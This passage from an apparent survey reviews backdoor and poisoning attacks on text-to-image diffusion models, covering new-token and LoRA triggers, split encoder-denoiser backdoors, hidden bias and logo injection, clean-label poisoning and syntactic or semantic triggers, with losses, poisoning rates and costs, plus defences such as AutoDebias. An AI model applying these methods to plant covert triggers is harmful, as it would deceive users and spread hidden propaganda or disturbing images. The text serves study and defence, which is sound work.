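One of the two kinds of trigger tested, the new-token trigger, uses Textual Inversion to add a vocabulary entry. The entry can be a made-up string or a pair of ordinary words that the software treats as a single token. In one example, "beautiful car" produced a Chow Chow, while "beautiful", "car" and "dog" kept their usual meanings. Because the new embedding enters the prompt only when the whole phrase is there, this kind of trigger avoids the problem that BadT2I had with parts of "I love diffusion". For the same reason, "beautiful red car" shouldn't activate it.

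A backdoor whose trigger is made of existing tokens can be trained with DreamBooth. The tokenizer splits "[V]" into characters already in its vocabulary, and the denoiser has to learn to associate "[V] dog" with something other than a dog. This conflicts with the meaning of "dog" it has already learned.

The table gives the results for ten combinations of trigger and target. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each measurement, and CLIP classified them.

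| Measure | New-token trigger | Existing-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| Clean prompts that still produce the requested object | 99–100% | 6–54% |

The second row gives averages for seven kinds of object, for which the original model scored 94 to 100%. The existing-token backdoors severely damaged the model. One that drew a can for "[V] car" produced no recognisable cars, fridges or backpacks in 100 attempts at each.

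Huang and colleagues conclude that new tokens make much better triggers than existing ones. Their results support this for the two methods as tested, but the DreamBooth procedure they describe has no utility loss, a training term that preserves normal behavior. BadT2I also retrains the denoiser and uses existing tokens, but its utility loss prevents damage to outputs on clean prompts. The missing utility loss may therefore explain more of the difference than the kind of token does.

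The photos also have to be consistent. When two of the six training photos showed the target and the rest showed what the caption described, new-token triggers worked at most 2% of the time. With five, they worked at least 98% of the time. Adding a single mismatched photo to someone else's training set would therefore probably not create a working backdoor.

New-token backdoors are well hidden in ordinary use but easy to find by inspecting the file. Huang and colleagues think they are hard to find because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which ones are new. However, the standard CLIP vocabulary is public, so a program could compare it with the file's vocabulary and print the additions. An entry for "beautiful car" would look suspicious in a file that supposedly adds a watercolour style.

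### From fixed pictures to "cool car"

A LoRA adapter can carry a backdoor without a new vocabulary entry. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that responded to a word at the end of the prompt by producing a fixed picture of either a cat or a hacker. They left the text encoder frozen. Most of the paper studies image generators that take no text, where the trigger is a visual pattern in the starting noise.

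The choice of word made a large difference. The table shows how often prompts from a set of Pokémon captions produced a picture close enough to the hacker image to count as a match.

| Trigger | Match with the trigger | Match without it |
|---|---|---|
| "latte coffee" | 100% | 4% |
| "mignneko" | 100% | 16% |
| "anonymous" | 88% | 78% |

The third adapter produced the hacker for most prompts, whether or not they contained the trigger. Chou and colleagues explain that the frozen encoder gives these captions almost the same embedding with "anonymous" as without it, so the denoiser can't distinguish them. With captions describing celebrities' faces, the same word produced the hacker 81% of the time, compared with 2% without it. How much a trigger changes the embedding may therefore depend on the kind of prompt it appears in.

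These adapters replace the whole picture, which a user would notice at once. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine a backdoor with a useful function. Its adapter, MasqLoRA, improves pictures of a subject such as cars, but the trigger "cool car" makes the model draw a cat, a dog or a plane. The adapter has to make "cool car" produce something completely different from "car", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

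Simply adding mismatched examples to the training data didn't work. An adapter trained this way produced the target in 5.4% of triggered pictures, similar to the poor results Chen, Li and colleagues had with poisoned training sets. Lyu and colleagues call the cause semantic conflict. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, so a correction that moves "cool car" towards a cat also affects "car", and the next ordinary example reverses the correction.

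They also say the adapter's low rank makes such a sharp distinction hard to learn. This is less convincing, because EvilEdit's simplest edit changes each matrix by $u\,c^T$, which has rank 1, so even the smallest adapter could store it. The adapters in *VillanDiffusion* had a lower rank than MasqLoRA's and still learned "latte coffee" perfectly. The main obstacle is probably the similarity of the two phrases.

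MasqLoRA therefore also changes the text encoder, so that the trigger gets a different embedding. An additional loss compares the trigger's embedding with two others:

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the trigger's cosine similarity to the target, such as "cat", and $s_n$ is its similarity to the ordinary word "car". The loss would be zero only if the trigger matched "cat" exactly and pointed in the opposite direction from "car". These conditions can't both hold, because "cat" and "car" don't have opposite embeddings. Training therefore produces a compromise that is close to "cat" and far from "car".

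The method also gives the mismatched examples more weight at the noisiest time steps, which determine the overall structure of the picture.

MasqLoRA succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. But as in EvilEdit's main test, all the triggered pictures came from a single prompt, "a photo of a cool car". For clean prompts on version 1.5, the pictures matched the text slightly less well than an ordinary adapter's (a CLIP score of 31.4 versus 32.4). When the researchers gave the additional loss too much weight, "car" alone also began to produce cats.

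A second test used adapters for six art styles, with "high-quality" as the trigger and nudity, gore or other disturbing content as the target. Success rates ranged from 75% to 88%. Many people habitually add "high-quality" to their prompts, so this backdoor would probably attract complaints soon after release.

With four MasqLoRA adapters in one model, the success rate fell to 91.6% for objects and 65.5% for styles, and clean pictures matched their prompts less well. All four adapters contained backdoors, but testing one backdoored adapter among several ordinary ones would be more realistic.

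Lyu and colleagues suggest checking an adapter by measuring the similarity between phrases such as "car" and "cool car" with and without it. An ordinary adapter changes the similarity slightly, while their backdoored adapter reduced it sharply. The check has to include the right pair of phrases, but a program could try many common adjectives with the adapter's advertised subject.

### Two harmless-looking halves

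Testing a single file with the right prompt would reveal any of the backdoors described so far. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) splits the backdoor between a text encoder and a denoiser, so testing either part with a clean partner does not reveal it. In the paper's example, a developer combines an encoder trained on anime vocabulary with a denoiser trained to imitate the style of Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

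The two halves communicate through a signature, an artificial pattern in the embedding. When a prompt contains the trigger, such as a Cyrillic "a", the altered encoder produces the ordinary embedding of the prompt with the signature added. The altered denoiser draws the target when it receives the signature. The researchers train the halves separately, with these backdoor losses:

$$L_E=\text{Dist}\big(\tilde E(y_t),\,e_t\big),\qquad L_D=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{b,t},t,e_t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

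$\tilde E$ is the altered encoder, $y_t$ is the triggered prompt, and $e_t$ is the embedding with the signature. $\text{Dist}$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $z_{b,t}$ is a noisy version of the target picture. Each half also has a utility loss for clean prompts. The two halves need to share only $e_t$.

Jiang and colleagues put the signature in the first vector of the embedding, but in CLIP's standard encoder that vector belongs to a start marker that comes before every word, so no trigger should be able to change it. The signal the denoiser uses may be somewhere else.

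For a fixed target image, the researchers measured the structural similarity between the generated images and the target, which is 1 for identical pictures. Images from triggered prompts scored 0.94 to 0.95 with both altered parts, but 0.11 with the altered denoiser and a clean encoder. The evidence that the altered encoder is harmless on its own is weaker, because the researchers show normal-looking sample pictures for it with a clean denoiser but give no score for triggered prompts.

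The attack also worked in all nine combinations of three encoders and three denoisers. In another test, "electric car" added a Tesla logo 94% of the time, and "doctor" produced a white doctor 97% of the time. The paper doesn't give these rates for the original model, so it isn't clear how much of the 97% the backdoor caused.

Approving each part separately therefore isn't enough. Someone testing the denoiser with a clean encoder could type the correct trigger and still get a normal picture, because a clean encoder never produces the signature. Someone testing the encoder could find the signature by comparing the encoder's embeddings with those of a trusted copy, but only with a prompt that contains the trigger. The safest test uses the exact combination the developer plans to run. Even then, the detectors that Jiang and colleagues tried were good at recognising the fixed image but mostly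 missed a change of style.

Hiding the attack this way reduces the number of victims, because it works only if a developer chooses both parts. Jiang and colleagues accept this and present the attack as a way to reach particular developers.

*LoRango* (2026) applies a similar idea to a pair of LoRA files. Each works as advertised when used alone or with ordinary adapters, but loading the two together steers the generated images towards the attacker's target. The partner file is the trigger, so the prompt doesn't need to contain anything unusual, and a filter for suspicious text wouldn't detect the attack.

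Sharing sites would struggle to test for this because there are so many possible pairs of adapters. Chen, Li and colleagues counted 261 new adapters on LibLib in one month. Those alone form almost 34,000 pairs, before counting pairs with older files.

### Making sensitive words fail

The publisher of an add-on can also use a backdoor to limit what other people do with it. Wu and colleagues call this concept censorship. Their example is a Textual Inversion file for the Eiffel Tower, which someone could use to make a picture of the tower on fire and spread a false rumour. The publisher makes "on fire" a trigger and a red teapot the target. The new word that the file adds still produces the tower normally in other prompts, but a prompt for the tower on fire produces a teapot.

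Concept censorship has an advantage over removing a concept from the model itself, as Struppek and colleagues did with nudity. A user can avoid a restricted model by downloading an unrestricted version, but concept censorship puts the restriction inside the add-on file the user wants, so it applies there too.

To create such a file, the publisher trains the new word's embedding on two sets of pictures. One set pairs pictures of the tower with ordinary captions, and the other pairs pictures of the teapot with captions that contain both the new word and "on fire". One embedding can have both effects because the encoder's output for each word also depends on the words before it.

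Wu and colleagues tested four cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content. People judged that 99 to 100% of pictures made with the protected files failed to show the forbidden combination, compared with 2 to 23% for ordinary files. The new word reproduced its subject slightly less accurately than before.

The trigger was also imprecise, and the word "fire" alone gave a protection rate of 99.5%. This imprecision helps a publisher who wants to prevent pictures of a burning tower, because it also blocks related wording.

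One file can block several words. With "on fire", "burning" and "nazi" all blocked, the protection rate was still 99%, but some targets merged. For example, an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. A single embedding can store only a limited amount of information, so Wu and colleagues suggest using several for a longer list of words.

They also tried to defeat the protection. Deleting one of several embeddings left the rate at 91% or higher and damaged the picture of the subject. Adding random noise to the embedding lowered the rate to no less than about 93%. Changing the forbidden word's embedding also failed, because a change large enough to weaken the protection destroyed the word's meaning.

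Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later presented the method under the name *THEMIS*, with tests on Latent Diffusion as well as Stable Diffusion.

The main weakness is that a determined user can do without the file. Wu and colleagues assume that the user can't make a new one, but anyone with a few photos of the subject could train an unrestricted version. Stable Diffusion can already generate famous landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower from their names, so those don't require a file at all. The protection is more useful for a private person or an original character whose pictures aren't widely available. The publisher also has to list the sensitive words in advance, and a synonym that isn't on the list may get past the protection.

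## Ordinary word pairs that add details nobody asked for

Most of the backdoors described so far make the model contradict the prompt, for example by drawing a teapot instead of a burning tower. The attack in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) keeps everything the user asked for and changes only details the prompt leaves open. When a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", the altered model still draws a president writing, but tends to make him bald and give him a red tie.

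The trigger is a noun paired with a verb or an adjective, both common words that users might type. Neither word is supposed to set off the attack alone. The researchers show sample pictures in which "boy" and "eating" add a Nike T-shirt, and others in which "student" and "reading" make the student look sad. They suggest that the attack could be used for advertising, political propaganda or spreading racial stereotypes.

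A clean model also draws some bald presidents, so the attack works by making a detail more frequent. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, who proposed a defence, define the bias as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{Bias}(c,a)=P(a\mid c)-P_{\text{desired}}(a\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a concept in the prompt, such as a president writing, and $a$ is an attribute the prompt doesn't mention, such as a red tie. $P(a\mid c)$ is the share of pictures of that concept that show the attribute, and $P_{\text{desired}}$ is the share an unbiased model would produce. Experiments usually use the clean model for comparison, although it has biases of its own.

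### Captions that leave out one detail

To plant such a bias, an attacker needs pictures that show the attribute and have both trigger words in their captions, and these are hard to find. In LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, Naseh and colleagues found 1,005 captions containing "president" and "writing", but only one of the pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. They found 88 captions containing "Einstein" and "writing", but none of the pictures showed a top hat, the attribute they wanted to add.

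The researchers therefore generated the pictures, starting with prompts from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote short prompts that contained the trigger words and the attribute, then expanded them into the detailed style that suits Midjourney. Midjourney made a picture from each prompt. The researchers then deleted the attribute from the text and used the rest as the caption. For example, a picture of a bald president in a red tie writing a speech would be captioned as a president writing a speech.

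That caption is accurate, and nearly all captions leave out details of this kind. BadT2I's object attack, in contrast, labels a picture of a cat as a dog. People who collect training data often use CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text don't match, which could remove the mislabelled cats. About 78% of the newly generated pairs scored above the threshold LAION used for its own collection, and the researchers kept only those. The paper is inconsistent about whether they measured the match before or after deleting the attribute, but leaving out a tie probably barely changes the score.

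The training set for each backdoor also includes ordinary pictures whose captions contain only one of the trigger words. Without these pictures, the model would partly respond to "president" alone, much as BadT2I responded to single words from its trigger phrase. The standard set had 400 poisoned image-caption pairs and 400 clean pairs for each of the two words. Adding more clean pairs made single words less likely to activate the backdoor.

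The rest is normal fine-tuning with no special loss, so the attacker doesn't have to control the training program. The researchers consider several attackers, including a company that biases its own model and an outsider who posts the pairs online, hoping a company will collect them.

To imitate the outsider's situation, the researchers mixed the poisoned pairs into datasets of 10,000 to 200,000 pictures. Even in the largest, where only 0.2% of the pairs were poisoned, the biased details appeared much more often than with the clean model. The researchers were fine-tuning an existing model, so the results don't show what would happen when training one from scratch on billions of pictures.

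The poisoned share of captions containing the trigger words may matter more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If only about 1,000 captions in LAION-400M contain both "president" and "writing", adding 400 poisoned ones would make more than a quarter of the captions with that pair poisoned. A rarer pair leaves fewer clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones. The attacker would still have to get hundreds of pictures into the dataset, which the experiment didn't test.

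Naseh and colleagues put the cost of an attack at $12.80 to $17.80. About 500 requests to Midjourney, at two to three cents each, yield 400 usable pictures for $10 to $15, and GPT-4 adds $2.80. The final version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), gives a total of $10 to $15. The detailed estimate covers only the poisoned pairs, not the 800 clean pairs, some of which came from an existing collection of Midjourney pictures, or the computing time for fine-tuning. An attacker who releases a finished model would have to pay for that computing, unlike an outsider who only supplies data.

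### How often the details appeared

The researchers began with one simple prompt for each backdoor, such as "A photo of a doctor reading a book", and generated 1,000 pictures from it. On average, about 94% showed the intended attribute.

A more realistic test used 300 prompts of different lengths for each backdoor, with 20 pictures per prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, was used to count the results with questions such as "Do you see a top hat?" Its answers agreed with people's on 97.6% of sampled pictures for skin colour and 90.4% for top hats. The table shows how often the attribute appeared when the prompt contained both trigger words.

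| Trigger words | Added attribute | Stable Diffusion version | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | XL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| Chinese, eating | Old | XL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |
| professor, cinematic | Female | XL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 2.0 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
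| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 2.0 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 2.0 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |

The paper summarises this as a fourfold to eightfold rise, which fits every case except the old Chinese person. The clean model already drew an old person in 44% of those pictures, so even a perfect attack could only have multiplied the rate by 2.3. Success rates alone would mislead here because they don't account for the clean rates. The success rates of 68.8% and 68.5% are nearly equal, but the backdoor is responsible for far more of the women than of the old people.

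The low share of female professors in the clean model is itself a bias. Naseh and colleagues note that a model's owner could use the same method to correct such imbalances.

On prompts with neither trigger word, the rates rose by less than two percentage points. The effect of one word alone varied a lot. The share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7% when the prompt contained "professor" without "cinematic", so that backdoor hardly depended on the pair. "Doctor" and "reading" each raised the share of dark-skinned people by about 20 points on their own. The rises for "Einstein" alone and "writing" alone were less than six points.

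It is less clear how often ordinary users would type these pairs. The researchers wanted to take their test prompts from two large collections of user-written prompts for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They found plenty with one of the trigger words but too few with both, so they had GPT-4 write all the prompts containing the pairs. "President" and "writing" are both common words, but people rarely seem to use them together in image prompts. An attacker who wants to reach many people would need a more frequent pair, but the attacker's captions would then have to compete with more ordinary captions containing that pair.

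### Why comparing picture and prompt doesn't help

A user who checks the picture against the prompt finds the president, pen and letter they requested. The prompt doesn't specify the president's hair, tie or office wall, so the model has to fill in those details, and any choice fits the request. The clean model draws a bald president in a red tie in about one of every eight pictures, so one such picture isn't evidence of tampering.

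CLIP similarity doesn't reveal the change either. For prompts with both trigger words, the backdoored and clean models both averaged around 20, within 0.1 of each other. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a sign that users won't notice the bias, because they think people mainly care whether the picture shows what they asked for. But the score is weak evidence of whether a person would find an extra detail odd, and the researchers didn't ask users what they noticed. Most people would probably ignore a red tie, but they might wonder why Einstein is wearing a top hat while writing postcards.

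They also argue that an attacker should avoid a rate close to 100%, because a detail that appears every time is easier to notice. By that reasoning, the lower rates in the table partly help the attacker. The simple prompts may be more likely to expose the attack, since someone who asks for "a doctor reading a book" ten times would get ten dark-skinned doctors, though they might still attribute this to the model's ordinary biases.

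### Burgers, coffee and company logos

This kind of attack is well suited to advertising because a logo can fit naturally into many scenes. In BAGM, a 2023 attack by Vice and colleagues, the single words "burger", "coffee" and "drink" trigger images with McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola branding, respectively. For example, a request for a cup of coffee produces one with a Starbucks logo on it.

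Anyone who asks for coffee activates such a trigger, so the brand reaches more people than it would with a pair like "boy" and "eating". But a tester would also find the logo sooner, since "coffee" is an obvious word to try. The tester might still think the logo appeared by chance, as with the Nike logos from poisoned adapters, unless a trusted copy of the model produced it less often.

Pairs of words allow more precise advertising. For instance, a sports brand might want its shirt on a boy who is eating but not on one who is crying. But Naseh and colleagues give only sample pictures for the Nike example, and no success rate.

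### Altered pictures that still match their captions

In the attack by Naseh and colleagues, each poisoned caption is accurate, but the attribute is visible in the picture, so someone who looked at all 400 pictures of presidents writing together would notice that every president was bald. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, hides the target in the training pictures too. It describes its method as the first "clean-label" backdoor attack on text-to-image models, meaning that every poisoned picture matches its caption.

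The pictures contain faint noise. According to a page of the same title on PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, the attacker takes the compressed version of an ordinary picture, shifts it slightly towards the compressed version of the target picture, and expands the result into pixels again. A person still sees the ordinary scene, but the denoiser trains on compressed pictures, so the shift can influence what it learns. Surprisingly, such a small shift can teach the model to draw the complete target, and the summary doesn't fully explain why.

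The trigger combines a synonym with a rearranged sentence. For example, "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". The backdoor is meant to activate only when a prompt has both the word "female" and the new structure. As in the attack with word pairs, the training data includes clean pictures whose captions contain only one half of the trigger. Adding these pictures reduced how often "female" alone activated the backdoor from 80.1% to 1.9%, and how often the structure alone did from 86.6% to 4.7%.

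The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three targets: a nude woman, a handgun in place of tableware, and a skeleton in place of a person. According to PaperNotes, people judged the attack successful in an average of 97.2% of cases, and an automatic classifier did so in 90.4%. Of the 3,650 training pairs, 50 (1.4%) were poisoned. With 30 poisoned pairs, the success rate was still 87.5%. The summary gives conflicting success rates for the first target, 99.4% and 97.2%.

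Three people inspected the 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and judged that every poisoned caption matched its picture. Content filters flagged none of the poisoned pictures, but they flagged all of those from earlier attacks with the same nude target, because those pictures openly showed nudity. Adding random noise to the training pictures reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero but made the pictures visibly grainy.

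This makes the attack hard to find in the data, but ordinary users are unlikely to type the trigger, because the rearranged sentence is grammatical but stilted. The attack suits someone who types the trigger themselves or distributes prompts for others to copy. It would be of little use to an advertiser who wants strangers to activate the backdoor by accident.

### Ten poisoned pictures

In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an attack that needs only ten poisoned pairs. The prompts are everyday phrases such as "a banana and a hand" or "a mouse and a cat", and the last word is the trigger. The target is an arbitrary picture that replaces the whole scene, so a user would notice it at once.

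The attack makes the target easier to learn by adding noise that raises its CLIP similarity to the caption. The unaltered targets scored about 0.2 with their unrelated captions, and genuine pairs scored a little over 0.3. With the noise added, the targets scored 0.67 to 0.83. A filter that removes poor matches would accept them, but one that also rejected implausibly good matches could catch them, because no genuine picture scores nearly that high. A person would catch them more easily, because the picture still looks like a plain yellow square while the caption is about a banana and a hand.

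The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, a newer model with 12 billion weights. They used three kinds of target and three trigger words for each model.

| Target | Attack success rate | With unaltered target pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture | 100% | 30–100% |
| Chessboard | 70–100% | 0–80% |
| Plain yellow | 40–70% | 0% |

The paper's figure of more than 90% therefore applies mainly to the detailed pictures. Each rate comes from ten images, so a single image changes it by ten percentage points. The standard for success was also low, since an image only had to look more like the target than like the clean model's picture. The last column shows that the added noise matters most for simple targets. Dai and colleagues think the model can learn a detailed picture more easily because it has already learned many of the picture's features.

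The backdoor also responded to more than the full trigger phrases. With detailed targets, "hand" usually worked without "banana", and related words worked too, more often when they were closer in meaning to the trigger. A released model that replaced most pictures of hands would not be useful. However, T2IShield, a detector that looks for unusual attention patterns, flagged only two of 60 prompts containing "hand".

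The ten poisoned pairs made up most of the training data, because the researchers added only three clean ones. The attack therefore needs few pictures and little time (about three minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.4), but the attacker has to run the fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that ten pictures could corrupt someone else's large dataset. The 50 pairs among 3,650 and the 400 among 200,000 are better evidence on that question.

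### Logos without a trigger

An advertiser could also get a logo into a model's pictures without using a trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) insert a logo into many training pictures where it looks natural, such as on a bag or a mug. The captions don't mention it. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts adding the logo to the pictures it generates, whatever the prompt. The researchers tested six real logos and eight that were new to the model, and people judged some of the results.

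Strictly speaking, this is data poisoning without a backdoor, because it changes the pictures generated from clean prompts. Without a trigger, the attack can reach any user, without anyone having to type particular words. An attacker who wants the logo everywhere also saves work by leaving out clean pictures. These made up two thirds of the pairs in the standard training set used by Naseh and colleagues, and their only purpose was to confine the effect to prompts with both words.

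An attack without a trigger is much more likely to be discovered. A company that generates a few hundred test pictures before releasing a model would probably see the same unfamiliar logo several times. If it compared the model with a trusted original, any prompt that left room for a logo could reveal the difference. With a trigger, the company's tests would have to include the right words. A trigger also lets the attacker choose the context, which matters for propaganda. For example, a red tie that appears only on presidents carries a message that would be lost if everyone wore one.

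Silent branding suits a logo that the attacker wants seen as often as possible and that looks harmless if someone finds it. A trigger is more useful when the added detail would cause trouble in the wrong picture.

### Looking for details nobody requested

Ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove these biases. When Naseh and colleagues trained two backdoored models on up to 50,000 clean pictures, the added details became rarer but stayed more common than in the clean model. Cai and colleagues designed AutoDebias to find the planted association and train the model against it.

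AutoDebias generates a few pictures from each suspicious prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures, lists details that keep appearing in them but aren't in the prompt. It also suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap if doctors keep wearing bandanas. A handful of pictures can share a detail by chance, so AutoDebias keeps only the details that are far more frequent than expected.

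The repair uses CLIP as a judge. The model generates new pictures from the affected prompts, and CLIP scores how well each one matches the unwanted detail and the alternatives. For one picture, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\sum_i w_i\big[t_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-t_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big]$$

where $s_i$ is the score for detail $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and the function $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The desired answer $t_i$ is 0 for the unwanted detail and 1 for each alternative. The loss is therefore large when a doctor still wears a bandana and small when the doctor wears a surgical cap. Another term discourages large changes to the picture. The program uses this training at every third step and trains on ordinary captioned pictures in between, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

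Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias on 17 backdoors they had planted in Stable Diffusion 2 using the method from *Backdooring Bias*. The backdoors added details such as mohawks, cowboy hats, sleeve tattoos and Nike T-shirts. AutoDebias identified the biases with 91.6% accuracy and reduced the backdoors' success rate from 90% to a negligible level. OpenBias, an earlier tool that looks for biases without a fixed list, had performed poorly at detecting planted ones.

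The detection test was easier than real use would be, because people first selected pictures that clearly showed the planted detail. Weaker biases are also harder to catch. On varied prompts, only one of the six biases in the earlier table, the dark-skinned doctor, rose far enough above its clean-model level for AutoDebias to act on it. AutoDebias would probably catch more of them on the simple prompts, where the attributes appeared more consistently.

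A bigger difficulty is choosing which prompts to examine. Users don't have to tell AutoDebias which added detail to look for, but it can find the detail only if the prompts contain the trigger. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives gives a million pairs. At ten pictures per pair, Gemini would have to examine ten million pictures in a full search. The method is more practical for someone who already suspects certain topics, such as a news organisation checking how a model portrays politicians.

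The repair could also overcorrect, because its training goal is to make the unwanted detail as rare as possible rather than to restore its normal frequency. A clean model draws some bald presidents, and a repaired model might draw fewer than that. This hardly matters for a Nike shirt, but for age, sex or skin colour it could replace one bias with another.

Finally, some biases have no fixed visual feature, such as a hat or a skin colour. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in module that gives pictures a subtle slant while keeping the meaning of the prompt. The slant can take a different form in each scene, so counting specific items such as ties and T-shirts would not find it.

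## Sentence structure and meaning as triggers

The trigger for most of these backdoors is a particular character, word or phrase, so someone who knows it can search a prompt for it. Two newer attacks use triggers that such a search would miss. In one, a certain order of nouns, verbs and prepositions activates the backdoor, whatever the words are. In the other, the trigger is the scene the prompt describes, however the user phrases it.

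The first attack appeared in 2025 as the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA). Zhang and colleagues later renamed their paper *Trigger without Trace* and reported the same 97.5% success rate. The second is SemBD, a semantic-level attack that Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

### A rare pattern of words

Zhang and colleagues took their idea from Hidden Killer, a 2021 attack by Qi and colleagues on programs that classify text. To find a suitable pattern, they used DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real people wrote for Stable Diffusion. A parser labelled the grammatical role of each word, and the researchers counted how often each sequence of roles occurred. They wanted a rare sequence that still made readable sentences. The one in their main experiments has eight words:

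| Determiner | Noun | Preposition | Determiner | Noun | Verb | Preposition | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His | dog | in | the | yard | barked | at | man |
| My | bag | on | the | table | fell | onto | ground |
| The | man | in | the | suit | walks | toward | office |

In one of the altered models, sentences with this structure produce a picture of the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight. The paper's main example, "His dog in the yard barked at the man", doesn't quite fit the pattern because it has a ninth word, "the" before "man". The appendix gives the sentence without that word. If both versions activate the backdoor, the trigger is looser than the researchers describe. If the extra word is a mistake, the more natural sentence wouldn't activate the backdoor.

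The missing article makes many of the sentences sound odd, such as "The bike in the garage parks beside wall" and "A rabbit in the yard darts toward burrow", although "Every child at the beach plays with sand" is ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues say the sentences look natural and resemble what real users would write, but they chose the pattern because real users seldom write it. A dropped "the" probably wouldn't arouse suspicion, since many people write prompts in a clipped style, but few would use the full pattern by chance.

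The trigger therefore suits someone who types it deliberately or gives other people prompts to copy. Unlike a Cyrillic letter, it still activates the backdoor when a user retypes the prompt on an ordinary keyboard, and a scan for unusual characters would not detect it.

### Learning an order instead of a word

IBA alters the text encoder with the same kind of teacher-student training as Rickrolling the Artist. GPT-4o wrote 1,100 sentences for each pattern, and people removed those that didn't fit. The student learned to map 900 of these sentences to the teacher's embedding of the target text. The sentences cover many subjects, so the subject doesn't predict the target.

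However, the sentences share simpler features. All 20 published examples of the eight-word pattern have "the" as the fourth word and end with a noun that has no article. An encoder could learn to respond to one of these features instead of the whole structure.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk through their choice of clean examples. They added, deleted or swapped words in the triggered sentences, then trained the student to encode the results normally. Without "His", the example about the dog still contains "the yard" and "at man" but no longer fits the pattern, so the student can't rely on either feature alone. The counterexamples in BadT2I served the same purpose for parts of a fixed phrase.

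In the sample pictures, adding, deleting or reordering words switched the backdoor off, and the model drew what the prompt described. When the researchers trained the model without the altered sentences, the success rate rose to 100%, but prompts that should have been clean also activated the backdoor. They give no false trigger rate for the finished attack, so it is unclear how often a sentence that nearly fits the pattern would still activate the backdoor.

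CLIP computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, so the words "His dog in the yard" get the same embeddings whether or not the rest of the sentence fits the trigger. In a clean example that changes only the end of the sentence, those words have to keep their normal embeddings. Most of the backdoor's effect must therefore come from the end of the prompt, including the filler tokens after the last word, whose embeddings can depend on the whole sentence.

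The researchers also tried three other patterns. All four had success rates above 94%, but longer patterns degraded images from clean prompts more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a long pattern leads the encoder to associate unrelated words with the target. Some of the longer patterns are lists rather than sentences, such as "A candle, a scented stick, the flame, the wick, light, warmth, cozy night setting". Many people write prompts as lists, so such a trigger might attract less attention than its length suggests.

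### From structure to meaning

The sentence "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly" appears in both papers, in IBA as one of many sentences with the right structure and in SemBD as one of many ways to describe a particular scene.

| Prompt | Has IBA's structure | Has SemBD's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| This cat in the yard chased after butterfly | Yes | Yes |
| The man in the suit walks toward office | Yes | No |
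| A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard | No | Yes |

SemBD's trigger consists of a subject (the cat), an action (chasing), an object (the butterfly) and a scene (the yard). Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor with 11 versions of a sentence with these elements, including "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly" and "The yard's cat dashed after the fluttering butterfly".

For the main test, GPT-5 wrote 100 versions that weren't in the training data. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of the paper's sample prompts replaces some words with emoji. A defender could list suspicious characters or words, but not every way of describing a cat chasing a butterfly.

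### Why paraphrases have similar embeddings

CLIP's training moved each caption's embedding towards its picture's embedding and away from those of other pictures. Two people might caption the same photograph "The cat chased a butterfly across the yard" and "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly". Training would move both captions' embeddings towards the photograph's, so they would end up close to each other.

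Chen and colleagues compared their 11 versions in an unaltered model and found that the embeddings were indeed similar. The embeddings were even more similar after the matrix $W_V$ converted them into values for cross-attention.

Cross-attention also makes word order less important, because the blend of values each region of the picture receives doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Rearranging a sentence changes the picture only because the text encoder gives the words somewhat different embeddings in their new positions.

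The paper also gives a mathematical argument. Let $T(y)$ and $T(y')$ be the embeddings of two versions of a sentence, and suppose that the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. The keys are $K(y)=W_K\,T(y)$, so

$$\lVert K(y)-K(y')\rVert=\lVert W_K\big(T(y)-T(y')\big)\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\lVert W_K\rVert$$

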